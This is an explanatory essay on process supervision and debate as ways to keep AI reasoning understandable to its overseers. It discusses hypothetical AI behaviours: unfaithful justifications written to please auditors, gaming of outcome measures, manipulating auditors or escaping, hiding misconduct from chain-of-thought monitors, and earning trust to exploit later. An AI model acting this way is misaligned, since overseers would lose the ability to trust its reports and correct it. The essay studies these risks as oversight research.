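# Requiring AI reasoning to be justified to humans, and the limits of understanding learned processes

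## What it means to require that AI reasoning be justified to humans

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training produces computations that nobody designed and that people mostly cannot read. One proposal for keeping such systems understandable is to reward them during training only for reasoning that they can justify to people. If this works, people will be able to follow the processes that survive training. Researchers mostly call this idea "process supervision". They disagree about whether it would work and how serious its drawbacks would be, and some of them have turned out to be discussing different proposals.

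Paul Christiano, who did much to originate the idea, described the dilemma behind it in 2018, while he was a safety researcher at OpenAI. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

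Christiano's way out starts from what people reward. Suppose an AI runs a company. Its owner could look only at the profit and pay no attention to how the AI makes decisions, an arrangement about which Christiano has serious safety concerns. He would rather have people evaluate a decision while it is still a proposal, and give it a high reward "because we understand why it's good". This does not dissolve the dilemma, since the argument about the accelerator is as inscrutable as before. It does fix what a solution has to supply, which is some way for the reasons to reach people in a form they can judge. (His own candidate in the interview is a debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge.)

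### How reward shapes a network

In machine learning, a reward is only a number. An overseer, meaning a person or a person aided by AI, scores something the system has produced. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the network's weights very slightly to make highly rated outputs more likely, and the process repeats. Christiano describes training in about these terms in the 80,000 Hours interview. After enough rounds, the network contains whatever computations led to high scores, which are called its learned processes.

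No one in this loop looks at the computation. The score is based on something the overseer can see, and the update strengthens whatever internal process produced it. Two quite different computations that yield the same output get the same score. An overseer who wants to shape the reasoning therefore has to make the reasoning, or at least a report of it, visible so that someone can score it.

Outcome supervision rewards only the final result and does not require the reasoning behind it to be justified to humans. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, illustrate this with MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games to copy. One component of MuZero looks like a model of the world because it takes a state and a move and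 computes the next state. But training tunes this component together with the rest of the program to pick good moves, so its "states" need not correspond to anything a chess player would recognise. The labels in a diagram of the program describe what the designers intended each component to do, which may differ from what it learned to do.

Process supervision rewards the steps of the reasoning according to how good the overseer judges them to be. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of somebody who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. A reasonable procedure starts by clarifying what kind of iron and what benefit the person means, and what finding would settle the decision. The reviewer then searches for candidate papers and checks whether each study addresses the question, whether its subjects resemble the person asking, whether it is a randomised controlled trial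 or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. The reviewer discards studies that fail any of these tests. If some remain, the reviewer combines them into an answer that explains the evidence. If none remain, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again.

The appeal of this approach is that a person can check every one of these steps without knowing whether iron will help. An outcome-supervised system would map the question straight to an answer, and to score that answer someone would have to know the right one already or wait to see how the patient's health turns out. The wait might be tolerable for iron, but with a forecast about the next thirty years or a decision about government policy, there may be no outcome to learn from in time. Ought gives this as one of its two main reasons for preferring to supervise process. People already rely on process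 in such cases. Engineers had no earlier James Webb Space Telescopes to learn from, but they expected the telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood, built from modules they understood.

Ought's other reason is that a system can game a measure of results. Such a measure is always a proxy for what people want, and it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measure than to do the work. Keeping measures of results out of the training loop removes that opportunity.

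Most real systems would mix outcome-based and process-based supervision. For example, an outcome-based program that advises a business learns from returns which past trades and hires look good in hindsight, while a process-based one imitates decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, judges good before seeing the results. A hybrid might use forecasts of long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good to the supervisor in advance. The mixing can also be less deliberate, because an overseer who approves a step on the grounds that similar steps have turned out well before is relying on results, even if no formula in the training code includes them.

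### Two proposals under one name

The proposal grew out of Christiano's writing on oversight. He described an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. He also saw that the overseer would need to know whatever the agent knows that bears on the choice, which is already difficult if the agent has learned some physics that the overseer doesn't know. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who give most of the credit for their ideas to Christiano and the machine-learning researcher Jon Uesato, developed the idea into a programme for building systems in their post. Later that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cited Ought and used the phrase for something rather different.

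Ought's version restricts the computation itself. The designer or a component of the system breaks a long task into short pieces that each make sense alone, and people supply demonstrations and feedback for each piece. Ought wants to limit both opaque computation and the unreadable information that passes between pieces. With little of either, a model has less room to build up knowledge that its overseers cannot follow. The record of how the system reached its final answer is then, more or less, the justification for that answer.

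Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, restricts what earns reward rather than how the system computes. During training, the system writes a plan for reaching a goal instead of trying to reach it. It earns reward if the plan makes sense to the people who read it, regardless of how well the plan would work.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) reports that he first took Karnofsky to be relying on some limit on opaque processing, and that it took many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out otherwise. On his revised reading, a system could brainstorm for five hours with no human able to see any of it, then propose sending a certain email, and this would still count as process-based supervision. But during those five hours the system must have no means of acting on the world, including through an internet connection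 or conversation with people. When it proposes a real-world step, the overseers sometimes freeze everything and evaluate how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out. The resulting update to the weights covers only what the system did since the end of the previous step. Training therefore never reinforces an action because of its effects in the world.

Karnofsky wants to change the AI's incentives by rewarding it for plans that humans approve instead of for results. A system rewarded for results can gain by tampering with any of the many things that affect the measured result, while a system rewarded for approved plans can gain by tampering only with one comparatively simple event, in which a human reads a plan and registers approval. He lists this among ways to build deliberately limited AI systems, which might help with jobs such as improving computer security, and does not propose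 it for all AI. Byrnes accepts the argument within those limits. He expects the explanations to grow more elaborate over time and gradually become manipulative, even false where the auditors cannot check, but he considers this much less bad than a system that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape.

Karnofsky's version has received more later work. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind developed it under the name "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, describes the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. Lindner explained the mechanics in an interview on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research. At each step the system gets an immediate reward, which mostly evaluates outcomes and is often zero while a plan is under way, plus an approval reward for how much sense humans think the step makes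 in the long term. Training pushes the system to maximise the sum of the two at each step, so results count a little, but only immediate ones.

The two versions would give people very different degrees of insight into a learned process. If Ought's version works, the overseer has seen most of the reasoning, whereas Karnofsky's can work even if the overseer has seen only a good proposal and knows nothing about the five hours behind it. The line between them is less sharp than the definitions imply. Even Ought's smallest step is the output of some opaque computation, as Byrnes points out in calling the word "process" almost a shell game, so the versions differ in how much can happen between one readable line and the next.

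### Legible, persuasive, faithful

A justification is the set of reasons a system gives people for an answer or a proposed action. A language model's justification is often a chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem before it answers. People praise justifications for being clear, convincing or honest, but these are separate properties.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Karnofsky illustrates it with a request for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best existing one. One system might produce hard-to-read software and a list of instructions for factory workers, and assure them that its past instructions have worked. Another might explain solar-panel engineering well enough that a team of readers could work out the rest of the process themselves. Both panels may be excellent, but only the second system's output is legible.

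Persuasiveness is how likely people are to accept a justification, whether or not it is correct. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

An example from Byrnes shows how a justification can be legible and persuasive without being faithful. An AI is working on cheaper LiDAR, the laser ranging that some cars use to sense their surroundings. It prints a step stating that it is uncertain how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposing to buy the relevant American safety standard for $225. The step is legible because anyone can follow it and confirm that the standard covers the point. It is persuasive because it sounds prudent and the sum is small, so most auditors would approve it. But the network may already contain the answer, to near certainty, from other material it has processed. The stated uncertainty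 would then play no part in producing the step, which would be there because similar steps score well with auditors. In that case the justification is unfaithful, and auditors could not tell this from the text. A complete printout of the network's internal activity during the same step would be perfectly faithful, but no auditor could read it.

An auditor can judge a reasoning step's legibility by reading it, and can measure its persuasiveness by asking other people. Faithfulness is harder to check because it depends on how the text relates to computation the auditor cannot see. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour directly from its internal activations and weights. Other researchers settle for monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, especially misconduct, from whatever the observer can see. A chain of thought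 could omit much of the real computation and still reveal misconduct.

### The claim as four premises

With these terms the proposal becomes an argument that one can test in pieces. To get from "reward only what the system can justify" to "people understand the processes that survive training", its supporters need four premises:

1. Overseers can tell good reasons from bad ones.
2. Rewarding good reasons yields reasoning that people can follow.
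3. The stated reasons are what produce the answer.
4. The capability cost, meaning the performance a system loses when it must reason in ways people can follow, is bearable.

The premise about overseers matters a great deal because training rewards the arguments they approve, whether or not those arguments are good. Every time an overseer approves a bad argument, training makes bad arguments of that kind a little more likely. Karnofsky worries in particular about "symmetric persuasion techniques", which work as well for false claims as for true ones, and he would select and train supervisors to resist them as far as possible. Requiring overseers to approve only what they understand helps less than it seems to, because any real action has some consequences they understand and many they have never thought about.

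Even if the overseers are good judges, the effect of their rewards on a network is an empirical question. The network can raise its score by reasoning more clearly or by presenting its reasoning more persuasively, and gradient descent moves towards whichever is easier to reach from the current weights. Only training experiments can settle how often careful judging prevents the second.

The two versions of the proposal differ in how much they depend on the premise that a system's stated reasons produce its answer. Ought's version depends on it fully, because the small steps are meant to show the overseer how the system reached its conclusion. Karnofsky's version can partly work without it. If a plan is sound and people have checked it, its origin may not matter much for that plan, and the system still hasn't been rewarded for meddling with the world. But without the premise, the overseer has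 no basis for predicting what the same network will do later on a problem where nobody checks.

Byrnes thinks that requiring AI reasoning to be justified to humans could limit very powerful systems so much that they would accomplish nothing significant. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that the loss of capability will shrink as people get better at building process-based systems.

The premises are also in tension with one another. Overseers who find that bad arguments have fooled them can reject whatever they cannot fully check, but then they also reject more good ideas, and the system loses more capability. The accelerator dilemma thus recurs on a small scale at every step. Developers can recover capability by allowing more opaque thinking between steps, but the more they allow, the weaker the case that the written reasons are the ones that determine what the system does. All four premises therefore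 have to hold in the same system, at the level of capability people want to use, rather than each in a different setting.

### Whether such a system would stay understandable

All four premises may hold for a system when it is built but fail later. Ought describes how builders could start with a sensible division of the task, track one overall measure of performance, and tune the parts to improve it. As the measure improves, the parts drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret any of them in isolation. In this sense outcome-based optimisation is an "attractor", a state that systems tend to fall into and have trouble leaving.

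Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that process-based systems could also be an attractor, because an advanced one could enforce its own rules. In such a system, one component suggests each action and gives reasons why the action is good. At some point it might suggest altering some weights merely because this improves overall results, even though the system would become less modular and harder to interpret. Another component, which checks suggestions for errors before they matter, would weigh the benefits and drawbacks and reject the change, because it breaks the rule that every component must have a clear role that makes sense apart from the overall objective. The system would likewise reject any other modification justified only by better results.

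They acknowledge that this argument is narrow. It applies to one system at a time, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and components that do not. They also think people are likely in good shape if most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation mixed in, when AI becomes powerful enough to transform society.

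The sharpest reply came from Ivan, a commenter on Ought's post. He agreed that an evaluator enforcing such a rule would keep the system understandable, but asked why its maintainers would adopt the rule when, in any concrete deployment, they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for results. Another commenter answered that maintainers have a selfish reason to care about process, because a system tuned only for results on one set of training cases may misbehave when conditions change, and its owners would not know why.

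Ivan's objection seems right as a criticism of the argument. Ought's four steps show that a system can keep a rule once it has one, but the evaluator is software that its owners can edit, so the stability has to come from them. The answer about changing conditions gives them a motive to keep the rule, but mainly in fields where failures are visible and expensive, whereas they can see a competitor's better results every day. Ivan thought process-based systems might win because they could be cheaper to build. A firm building a robotic arm could connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network through a shared description of objects. This would cost much less than training one network from end to end, because many other products would share the cost of the parts. The interfaces between components would then stay readable for economic reasons, though what happens inside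 each component would not.

Whether maintainers keep refusing changes that nobody can explain depends on how much performance they give up by doing so. A modest preference for understandable systems might be enough to sustain the rule if the loss is small, but if it is large, the rule probably won't last once a serious competitor appears.

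## Arguments over whether explicit reasoning can keep up with learned judgement

Developers who require AI systems to give readable reasons will lose little performance if explicit steps, which someone could write down and check, can achieve nearly everything that a large network achieves by judgement nobody can spell out. If much of a network's skill has no written equivalent, a system held to justifiable reasoning will either be weak or write justifications that have little to do with how it decides. The main arguments on both sides date from 2018 to 2023 and rest mostly on examples and definitions, with few measurements.

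### What AlphaGo could show of its reasoning

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as his example. AlphaGo consists roughly of a tree search that plays out possible continuations and a neural network that rates how promising a position is. The search is easy to show to people because a sequence of board positions is already a kind of argument. The ratings depend on what the network has retained from a huge number of games, and it is extremely hard to trace a particular rating back to particular games. AlphaGo could therefore present its search but not the basis for its ratings, which is the most important part of its reasoning.

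Kulveit thinks human experts are similar, in that mastering a field often means having a well-trained black box whose output arrives as a feeling, with some explicit reasoning on top. He also thinks a separate mental process produces justifications, often after the conclusion has been reached. This can sometimes be seen when someone refutes a person's stated argument and the person's conclusion barely changes, which shows that the conclusion did not depend on that argument.

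Programmers could easily give AlphaGo the same habit by having it search for a few continuations that happen to agree with the network's rating and display only those. A viewer might well find them convincing but would still have only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position as it did. The display would be legible and persuasive but unfaithful, even though the program has no intent to deceive.

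Kulveit argues that a strong demand for reasons puts pressure on whatever generates justifications, which counts against the premise that the stated reasons produce the answer. Kulveit also disputes the premise that the loss of capability is bearable, arguing that a Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player, and that AlphaGo would play worse if it used much more of its computation for search and less for the network.

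He also sees a danger on the listener's side. Suppose someone asks a friend why a certain person shouldn't be taught a personal productivity system. The friend's real reason is a feeling, based on experience with a hundred or so people met on courses. When pressed for something more explicit, the friend mentions two Twitter threads, one about research on similar techniques that fails to replicate and one about research linking over-organised lives to lower creativity. The questioner points out that those studies are weak, and the friend drops the judgement, even though it was better than the argument offered for it.

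Kulveit was writing about norms of discussion between people, and he thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. His argument about justifications seems to carry over to training quite well, because gradient descent would apply the pressure directly to the weights. His argument that explicable play is weaker carries over less securely. He doesn't estimate how much weaker it would be, and the difference surely varies between Go and, say, reviewing medical evidence. It may also change over time, since researchers have had some success in teaching people what chess networks have learned.

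He recommends describing the black box. The friend could say that the feeling comes from a hundred cases and that similar feelings have proved right more than half the time. This gives others a reason to trust the friend, but it doesn't help them follow how the friend reached the judgement.

### Yudkowsky on words and thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more radical version of the same worry. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he argues that words only trace people's real thoughts, and that the parts underneath never appear in text and so can't be in any dataset. He concludes that it is hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely by imitation of human writing, unless the system is capable enough to figure out the humans behind the writing. He thinks such a system would no longer really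 be imitating them.

If he is right, restricting a system to reasoning that people can put into words makes it far less capable, and without that restriction the system does much of its reasoning in ways that words don't capture. The argument therefore counts against two premises. But it rests on a guess about how much useful thought can't be put into words, which nobody could measure when he wrote.

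Yudkowsky's argument about optimisation is tighter. Suppose an overseer reads a system's reasoning and lowers the reward whenever a thought looks like the start of misconduct. The system's score rises just as much if such thoughts become harder to recognise as if they become rarer. Yudkowsky concludes that optimising against an interpreted thought also optimises against interpretability, so using the overseer's means of inspection in training would make it work less well. This bears on the premise that rewarding good reasons yields reasoning people can follow. The argument establishes that there is pressure towards both outcomes, but not which pressure is stronger in a given training run.

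Yudkowsky also doubts that overseers can be good judges, even when nobody is hiding anything. He gives the example of people in the thirteenth century, who could look at a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses regularities of physics they don't know about. He argues that if people can fully foresee the effects of an AI's plans in some field, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

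If the question is whether a justification could exist at all, I think the example proves less than he wants, and a reader in the thirteenth century might say the same. A system could show things other than a design.

A patient teacher could start with evaporation and pressure, demonstrate each by experiment, and explain the air conditioner some months later. The important questions are then how long the teaching takes and whether anyone is willing to wait.

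His point about human error is harder to answer by teaching. People who rate a system's work make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to predict their approval perfectly will also learn when they approve of the wrong thing.

### What an auditor would have to know

Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that an AI would be less capable under Karnofsky's version, in which auditors reward proposed steps before anyone carries them out. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI that doesn't care whether the project succeeds, only how its very next step would look in an audit. Even a lazy employee is different, because the employee knows that someone may answer the email and that next week's meeting will happen. Byrnes compares the AI to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven.

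Suppose such a system is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what tempering temperature its factory uses for steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a good deal about metallurgy, aerospace engineering and the design so far. The auditor also has to do more than confirm that the question is sensible. Because the AI has no stake in the project apart from its score, the audit must distinguish the proposal that moves the work forward from perhaps a million superficially similar ones. Byrnes expects the project to go badly until audits become nearly as laborious as redoing the work.

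Requests for information raise a related problem. In his example of the laser safety standard, auditors can ask themselves whether they would be uncertain about the legal limit. But they have time and life experience that the AI lacks, and are missing context that it has, so their uncertainty is a poor guide to the AI's. Training would then produce requests that look as if they would clear up the AI's confusion but might not.

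Some actions are good for reasons people can't see. Byrnes mentions AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators at first took for a mistake. Auditors who reward only what looks good in advance would discourage moves like this. Thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this problem, though Byrnes doubts they would eliminate it.

He doesn't think shortening the opaque stretches between printed steps would fix the proposal. If each stretch contains very little computation, he no longer worries that the system will turn on its overseers, but he also no longer believes it can do much useful work. If the stretches are long, training rewards any hidden thinking that improves the next printout, including planning, inventing strategies and predicting how the audit will go.

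How much to trust this argument depends on what kind of AI one expects. Byrnes assumes systems that learn by trial and error, using a model of the world and an estimate of how good each situation is, somewhat as a brain does over a lifetime. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models, and he allowed that in 2023 the loss of capability might be zero or even negative. Developers have since trained language models heavily with rewards, so current systems fall somewhere between his two cases.

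### An overseer that knows whatever the system knows

Most of these objections assume an overseer who knows less than the system. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to describe an overseer for whom this would not be true. It starts from the question of whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. Christiano calls the property he wants "ascription universality". A question-answering system A has it, roughly, if A is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. Here A would be the overseer with all its aids, and C would be the network or the training run that produced it.

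The definition starts with A's beliefs, which people can find out by asking A. If A says there are probably infinitely many twin primes, A counts as believing it. Asking wouldn't work for a dishonest system, but it suits an overseer whose answers people intend to use.

C may not answer questions at all, so its beliefs have to be inferred by interpreting it. One can treat a chess program as trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. One can also look at what a program's behaviour depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, in some sense it knows that the number is prime. One can even ascribe beliefs to a single part of a program. Christiano doesn't choose among such methods. A has to compete with the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C, where "reasonable" means roughly that the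 interpreter doesn't do the hard reasoning itself.

The next step is to say what "better informed" means. It can't mean being more accurate about every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will usually move in the wrong direction on some other question. Christiano instead takes the standpoint of a particular person who is deciding whom to trust. Write E for that person's expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for C's. Then A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

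E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The left side is what the person expects X to be after learning Φ. The right side is what the person then expects A's estimate of X to be. If the two sides are always equal, the person keeps trusting A whatever they learn about A and C. For example, if they learn that A's estimate of the chance of a bridge collapsing is 2 per cent and C's is 30 per cent, they will still settle on 2 per cent, because they think A's estimate already reflects any useful information C has.

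No fixed overseer A could dominate every computation C, since some computation is always more sophisticated than A. So the definition uses a family of overseers, written A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of C. Christiano is mainly interested in the case where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C. In the practical version, the overseer can also use C as a hint, for example by sharing a network's weights and activations throughout its training. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the answers of A[C] dominate all the beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to C.

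Such an overseer would close much of the gap critics point to. If a network had already learned the legal limit for laser pulses, the overseer would know the limit too and could mark down reasoning that falsely presented it as uncertain. If C proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, A[C] would know about the backdoor. C could still get lucky by relying on an assumption that A considers implausible but turns out to be true, though nobody would have reason to expect this in advance. The property would directly support the premise that overseers can tell good reasons from bad ones. It would also make the faithfulness of the written reasons less important, because the overseer would no longer depend on them to find out what the network had learned.

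### How the overseer might find out

Christiano's main candidate is HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question by passing subquestions to other people, who can get help in the same way. Debate between AI systems is another candidate. To see whether HCH could work, *Towards formalizing universality* considers a computation that searches for any program that predicts past data well and then uses it on new questions.

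The easiest case is a program that reasons by deduction, for example from the rules of poker and an axiom that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions and see that the axioms account for the past data. Once the overseer trusts the axioms, they can repeat the deductions on new cases.

The overseer's task is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom and the room contains Alice and Bob. The simulation may imply much about them without representing either as a person. The overseer has to find a "bridging hypothesis", a rule that connects facts about atoms to facts about people.

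Christiano's most difficult example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy certain constraints, the program picks the one that maximises a particular mathematical quantity. One entry is the forecast. The others could be read as beliefs about other things, but they are unlabelled, so the overseer has to search for an interpretation. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than the original search for the program. The right interpretation should stand out because it explains both why the table satisfies the constraints and why its forecasts come true.

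Christiano describes this reasoning as speculative, and he expects that some good strategies have no clean, understandable argument for them. A universal overseer would then have to infer from such a strategy's record of success that it works. This concedes a substantial point to Kulveit, although Christiano still requires the overseer to work out whatever else the strategy implies about the world.

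Christiano thinks none of his practical candidates is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. He says the largest source of informality in his definition of universality is what counts as a reasonable way to ascribe beliefs. One commenter objected that an interpreter who infers an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its outputs ends up prescribing those beliefs. Christiano can reply that he doesn't need a single correct interpretation because the overseer must match every reasonable one, but that makes it more important to know which interpretations are reasonable. The definition also depends on whose trust is at stake. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's standpoint unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows.

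### Whether explicit reasoning could match Ramanujan

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a good test case because he often produced correct results without being able to say much about how he reached them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) recalls a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. When asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

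The puzzle's answer is easy to check, since in a street of 288 houses the numbers on either side of house 204 both add up to 20,706. Explicit reasoning can also recover the method. If the street has n houses and the answer is house x, the puzzle's condition simplifies to (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. So (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to the square root of 2, whose continued fraction supplies the candidates. But a derivation written afterwards shows only that explicit reasoning can catch up with this one answer. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct, in some cases many decades later.

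Zhu agrees that explicit verbal reasoning is adequate for verifying results like Ramanujan's, but sees no reason to think it could replicate the intuitions that produced them. Universality seems to require that it could, because HCH would have to know everything known by an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. The example supports the premise that overseers can judge reasons, at least where proofs are available, but casts doubt on the premise that the loss of capability is bearable.

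Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, replied to Zhu that HCH would probably have to reverse engineer the theorem-prover, understand how and why it works, and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible in principle but doubted Christiano's assumption that if a computation needs a budget of N, HCH needs only kN to dominate it, for some constant k. Dai thought the budget HCH needs could easily grow much faster than that. HCH might have to disentangle convoluted algorithms, or first develop a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows.

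Dai concluded more generally that if an overseer understands everything a network is doing, and training moves the network in small steps, the overseer is in effect programming it by hand, very slowly. Dai thought this method was unlikely to compete with machine learning that has no such restriction.

Christiano answered that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If Ramanujan's hunches keep turning out to be provable, an overseer can rely on them without reproducing them. An extra obligation arises only when the same intuition implies things nobody can check against the record. Even then, the overseer has an ordinary reason to trust it, because "this process outputs true statements" is a simpler hypothesis than "this process outputs true statements only where I can check". Dai worried that the second hypothesis might still have a probability of almost 50 per cent,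 which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from, and added that the second hypothesis is catastrophic only if the process is actively steering towards a bad outcome.

That last case matters most for safety. A process might output true statements to earn trust and exploit it later. Its past outputs would look the same as an honest process's, so the overseer would have to know what was happening inside it. Christiano maintained that the overseer must know which facts the model knows, which takes less than a full understanding of how it works. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. It probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than designing the same model by hand.

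The reply answers Dai's objection for simple methods and for intuitions whose track record can be checked. For a large network that might be earning trust strategically, the effort needed to find out what it knows is still a guess. Another commenter suggested a cautious fallback for one application: the overseer labels anything it can't understand within the budget as problematic. That would keep oversight intact, but the system would lose insights like Ramanujan's when the methods behind them took too long to decipher.

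The exchange also changes what counts as a justification. Trusting a theorem-prover because its theorems keep turning out to be correct may be rational, and it is close to what Kulveit recommends for human experts. But someone who does this can't follow the process that produced the theorems, so these cases break the original promise that people would understand what survives training.

### Intuition as compressed argument

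Christiano (2018) narrows the gap differently, by arguing that intuition and argument are less separate than the AlphaGo example makes them look. *Argument, intuition, and recursion* describes an economist who wants to know how a steel tariff would affect employment. She calculates the result using a textbook model. After enough such exercises, she can roughly predict a model's result without calculating it. She then uses these quick judgements in more complicated arguments, for instance to see which changes to the model would alter its conclusion. In time she can predict the results of those arguments too, and the cycle repeats.

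Her intuitions at the end are justified in a sense, because they all follow from the textbook assumptions. But the full explanation grows geometrically with each cycle and soon becomes too long for anyone to write out. Similarly, the rules of Go determine the value of every position, so a network's rating approximates the result of an exhaustive search that would be far too large to perform. On this view, there is an argument behind AlphaGo's judgements, but it is too long to present.

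Christiano suggests that people who have to judge such intuitions sample the arguments behind them. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree on a complicated question, and an observer, Judy, wants to know who is right. Alice breaks her view into simpler claims, and she and Bob find the one on which they differ most. They repeat this until they reach a point Judy can decide herself. Her decision shows that at least one of them was wrong about what she would conclude, and whoever was wrong adjusts. Over many rounds, Alice and Bob may converge, or Judy may learn whose judgement to rely on, after looking at only a tiny part of the tree of arguments.

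This supports the premise that overseers can judge. It also suggests that requiring justification may reduce capability less than Kulveit fears, since a system could keep its fast judgements and defend a few of them when challenged. However, Christiano says he has little empirical evidence that the method works, and that intuitions trained against the real world are better where there is enough data. Such an intuition, like an experienced doctor's sense that a patient is about to get worse, may contain information that no argument from agreed assumptions would yield. Even where the method works, it extracts only the consequences of Judy's own beliefs and standards of evidence.

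### Whether AI science will look like human science

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, focuses on what is likely rather than what is possible in principle. Christiano finds it quite possible that AI systems will build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise, even if their minds are very different from human ones. AI systems are also fast and cheap, so they may transform the world well before they need to understand it better than people do. In that case, the loss of capability from keeping reasoning readable might stay tolerable through the period that matters most for safety.

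He finds Yudkowsky's claim that too much of thought lies below the surface for imitation to work fairly plausible but far from obvious. Five years of progress in language modelling had moved him to roughly even odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI becomes transformative. There are also many methods between copying individual steps of reasoning and training only on results. He warns that he mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them, and that imitation is not among his central hopes.

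In a footnote to the same reply, Christiano acknowledges that human-style scientific understanding, even when automated, may be significantly less efficient than using gradient descent to find opaque models of the world. It may then be inevitable that AI systems understand things people don't, even if the systems are trying to help people do science. This is essentially Kulveit's argument about Go applied to research as a whole, and Christiano doesn't claim to have refuted it. The disagreement is about relative efficiency, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had direct evidence on that question.

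He is more confident about people's ability to judge work. He argues that in practical research and development, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain, so people could check contributions they could never have produced. Ramanujan's theorems fit this claim well, but Byrnes's question about the bolt supplier fits it badly, because the question's value depends on the whole design and no short test reveals it. The claim is probably strongest for finished results, such as proofs and working devices, and weaker for the intermediate steps that people score under process supervision.

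Verification also gets harder if a system becomes good at persuading people before it becomes good at the work, because the overseers' approval then stops being good evidence at about the time it is most needed. Yudkowsky appears to expect highly persuasive systems by the time AI can do anything decisive. Christiano thinks the order could easily go either way for minds with a human profile of abilities. But he thinks research ability is much more likely to come first if that is what developers want, because they would train the systems mainly for research and give them tools and collaborators suited to it.

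## What theory says about a judge weaker than the system it judges

An overseer can check a short proof line by line, but could not read all of an argument with a million steps. Theorists have asked how much a limited judge could still learn from systems that can handle such arguments. The answer depends heavily on how much computing power the theorists assume the systems have.

### Settling a dispute on one step

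*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both systems by having them play each other many times.

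Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. It follows a single line of objection and reply until it reaches something the judge can settle, and a debater who abandons that line loses.

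The full reason for the answer is the tree of all possible objections and replies, which is far too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues argue that one path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree, provided both debaters are strong. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game learns something about which player is better without being able to evaluate their moves.

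Counting primes is a case where this can work exactly. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. She must also state how many are below 512, which fixes her figure for the upper half. The correct figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob identifies a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge has done some subtraction and one primality test instead of about a thousand. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, of which there are more than 10³⁰, a hundred splits would be enough.

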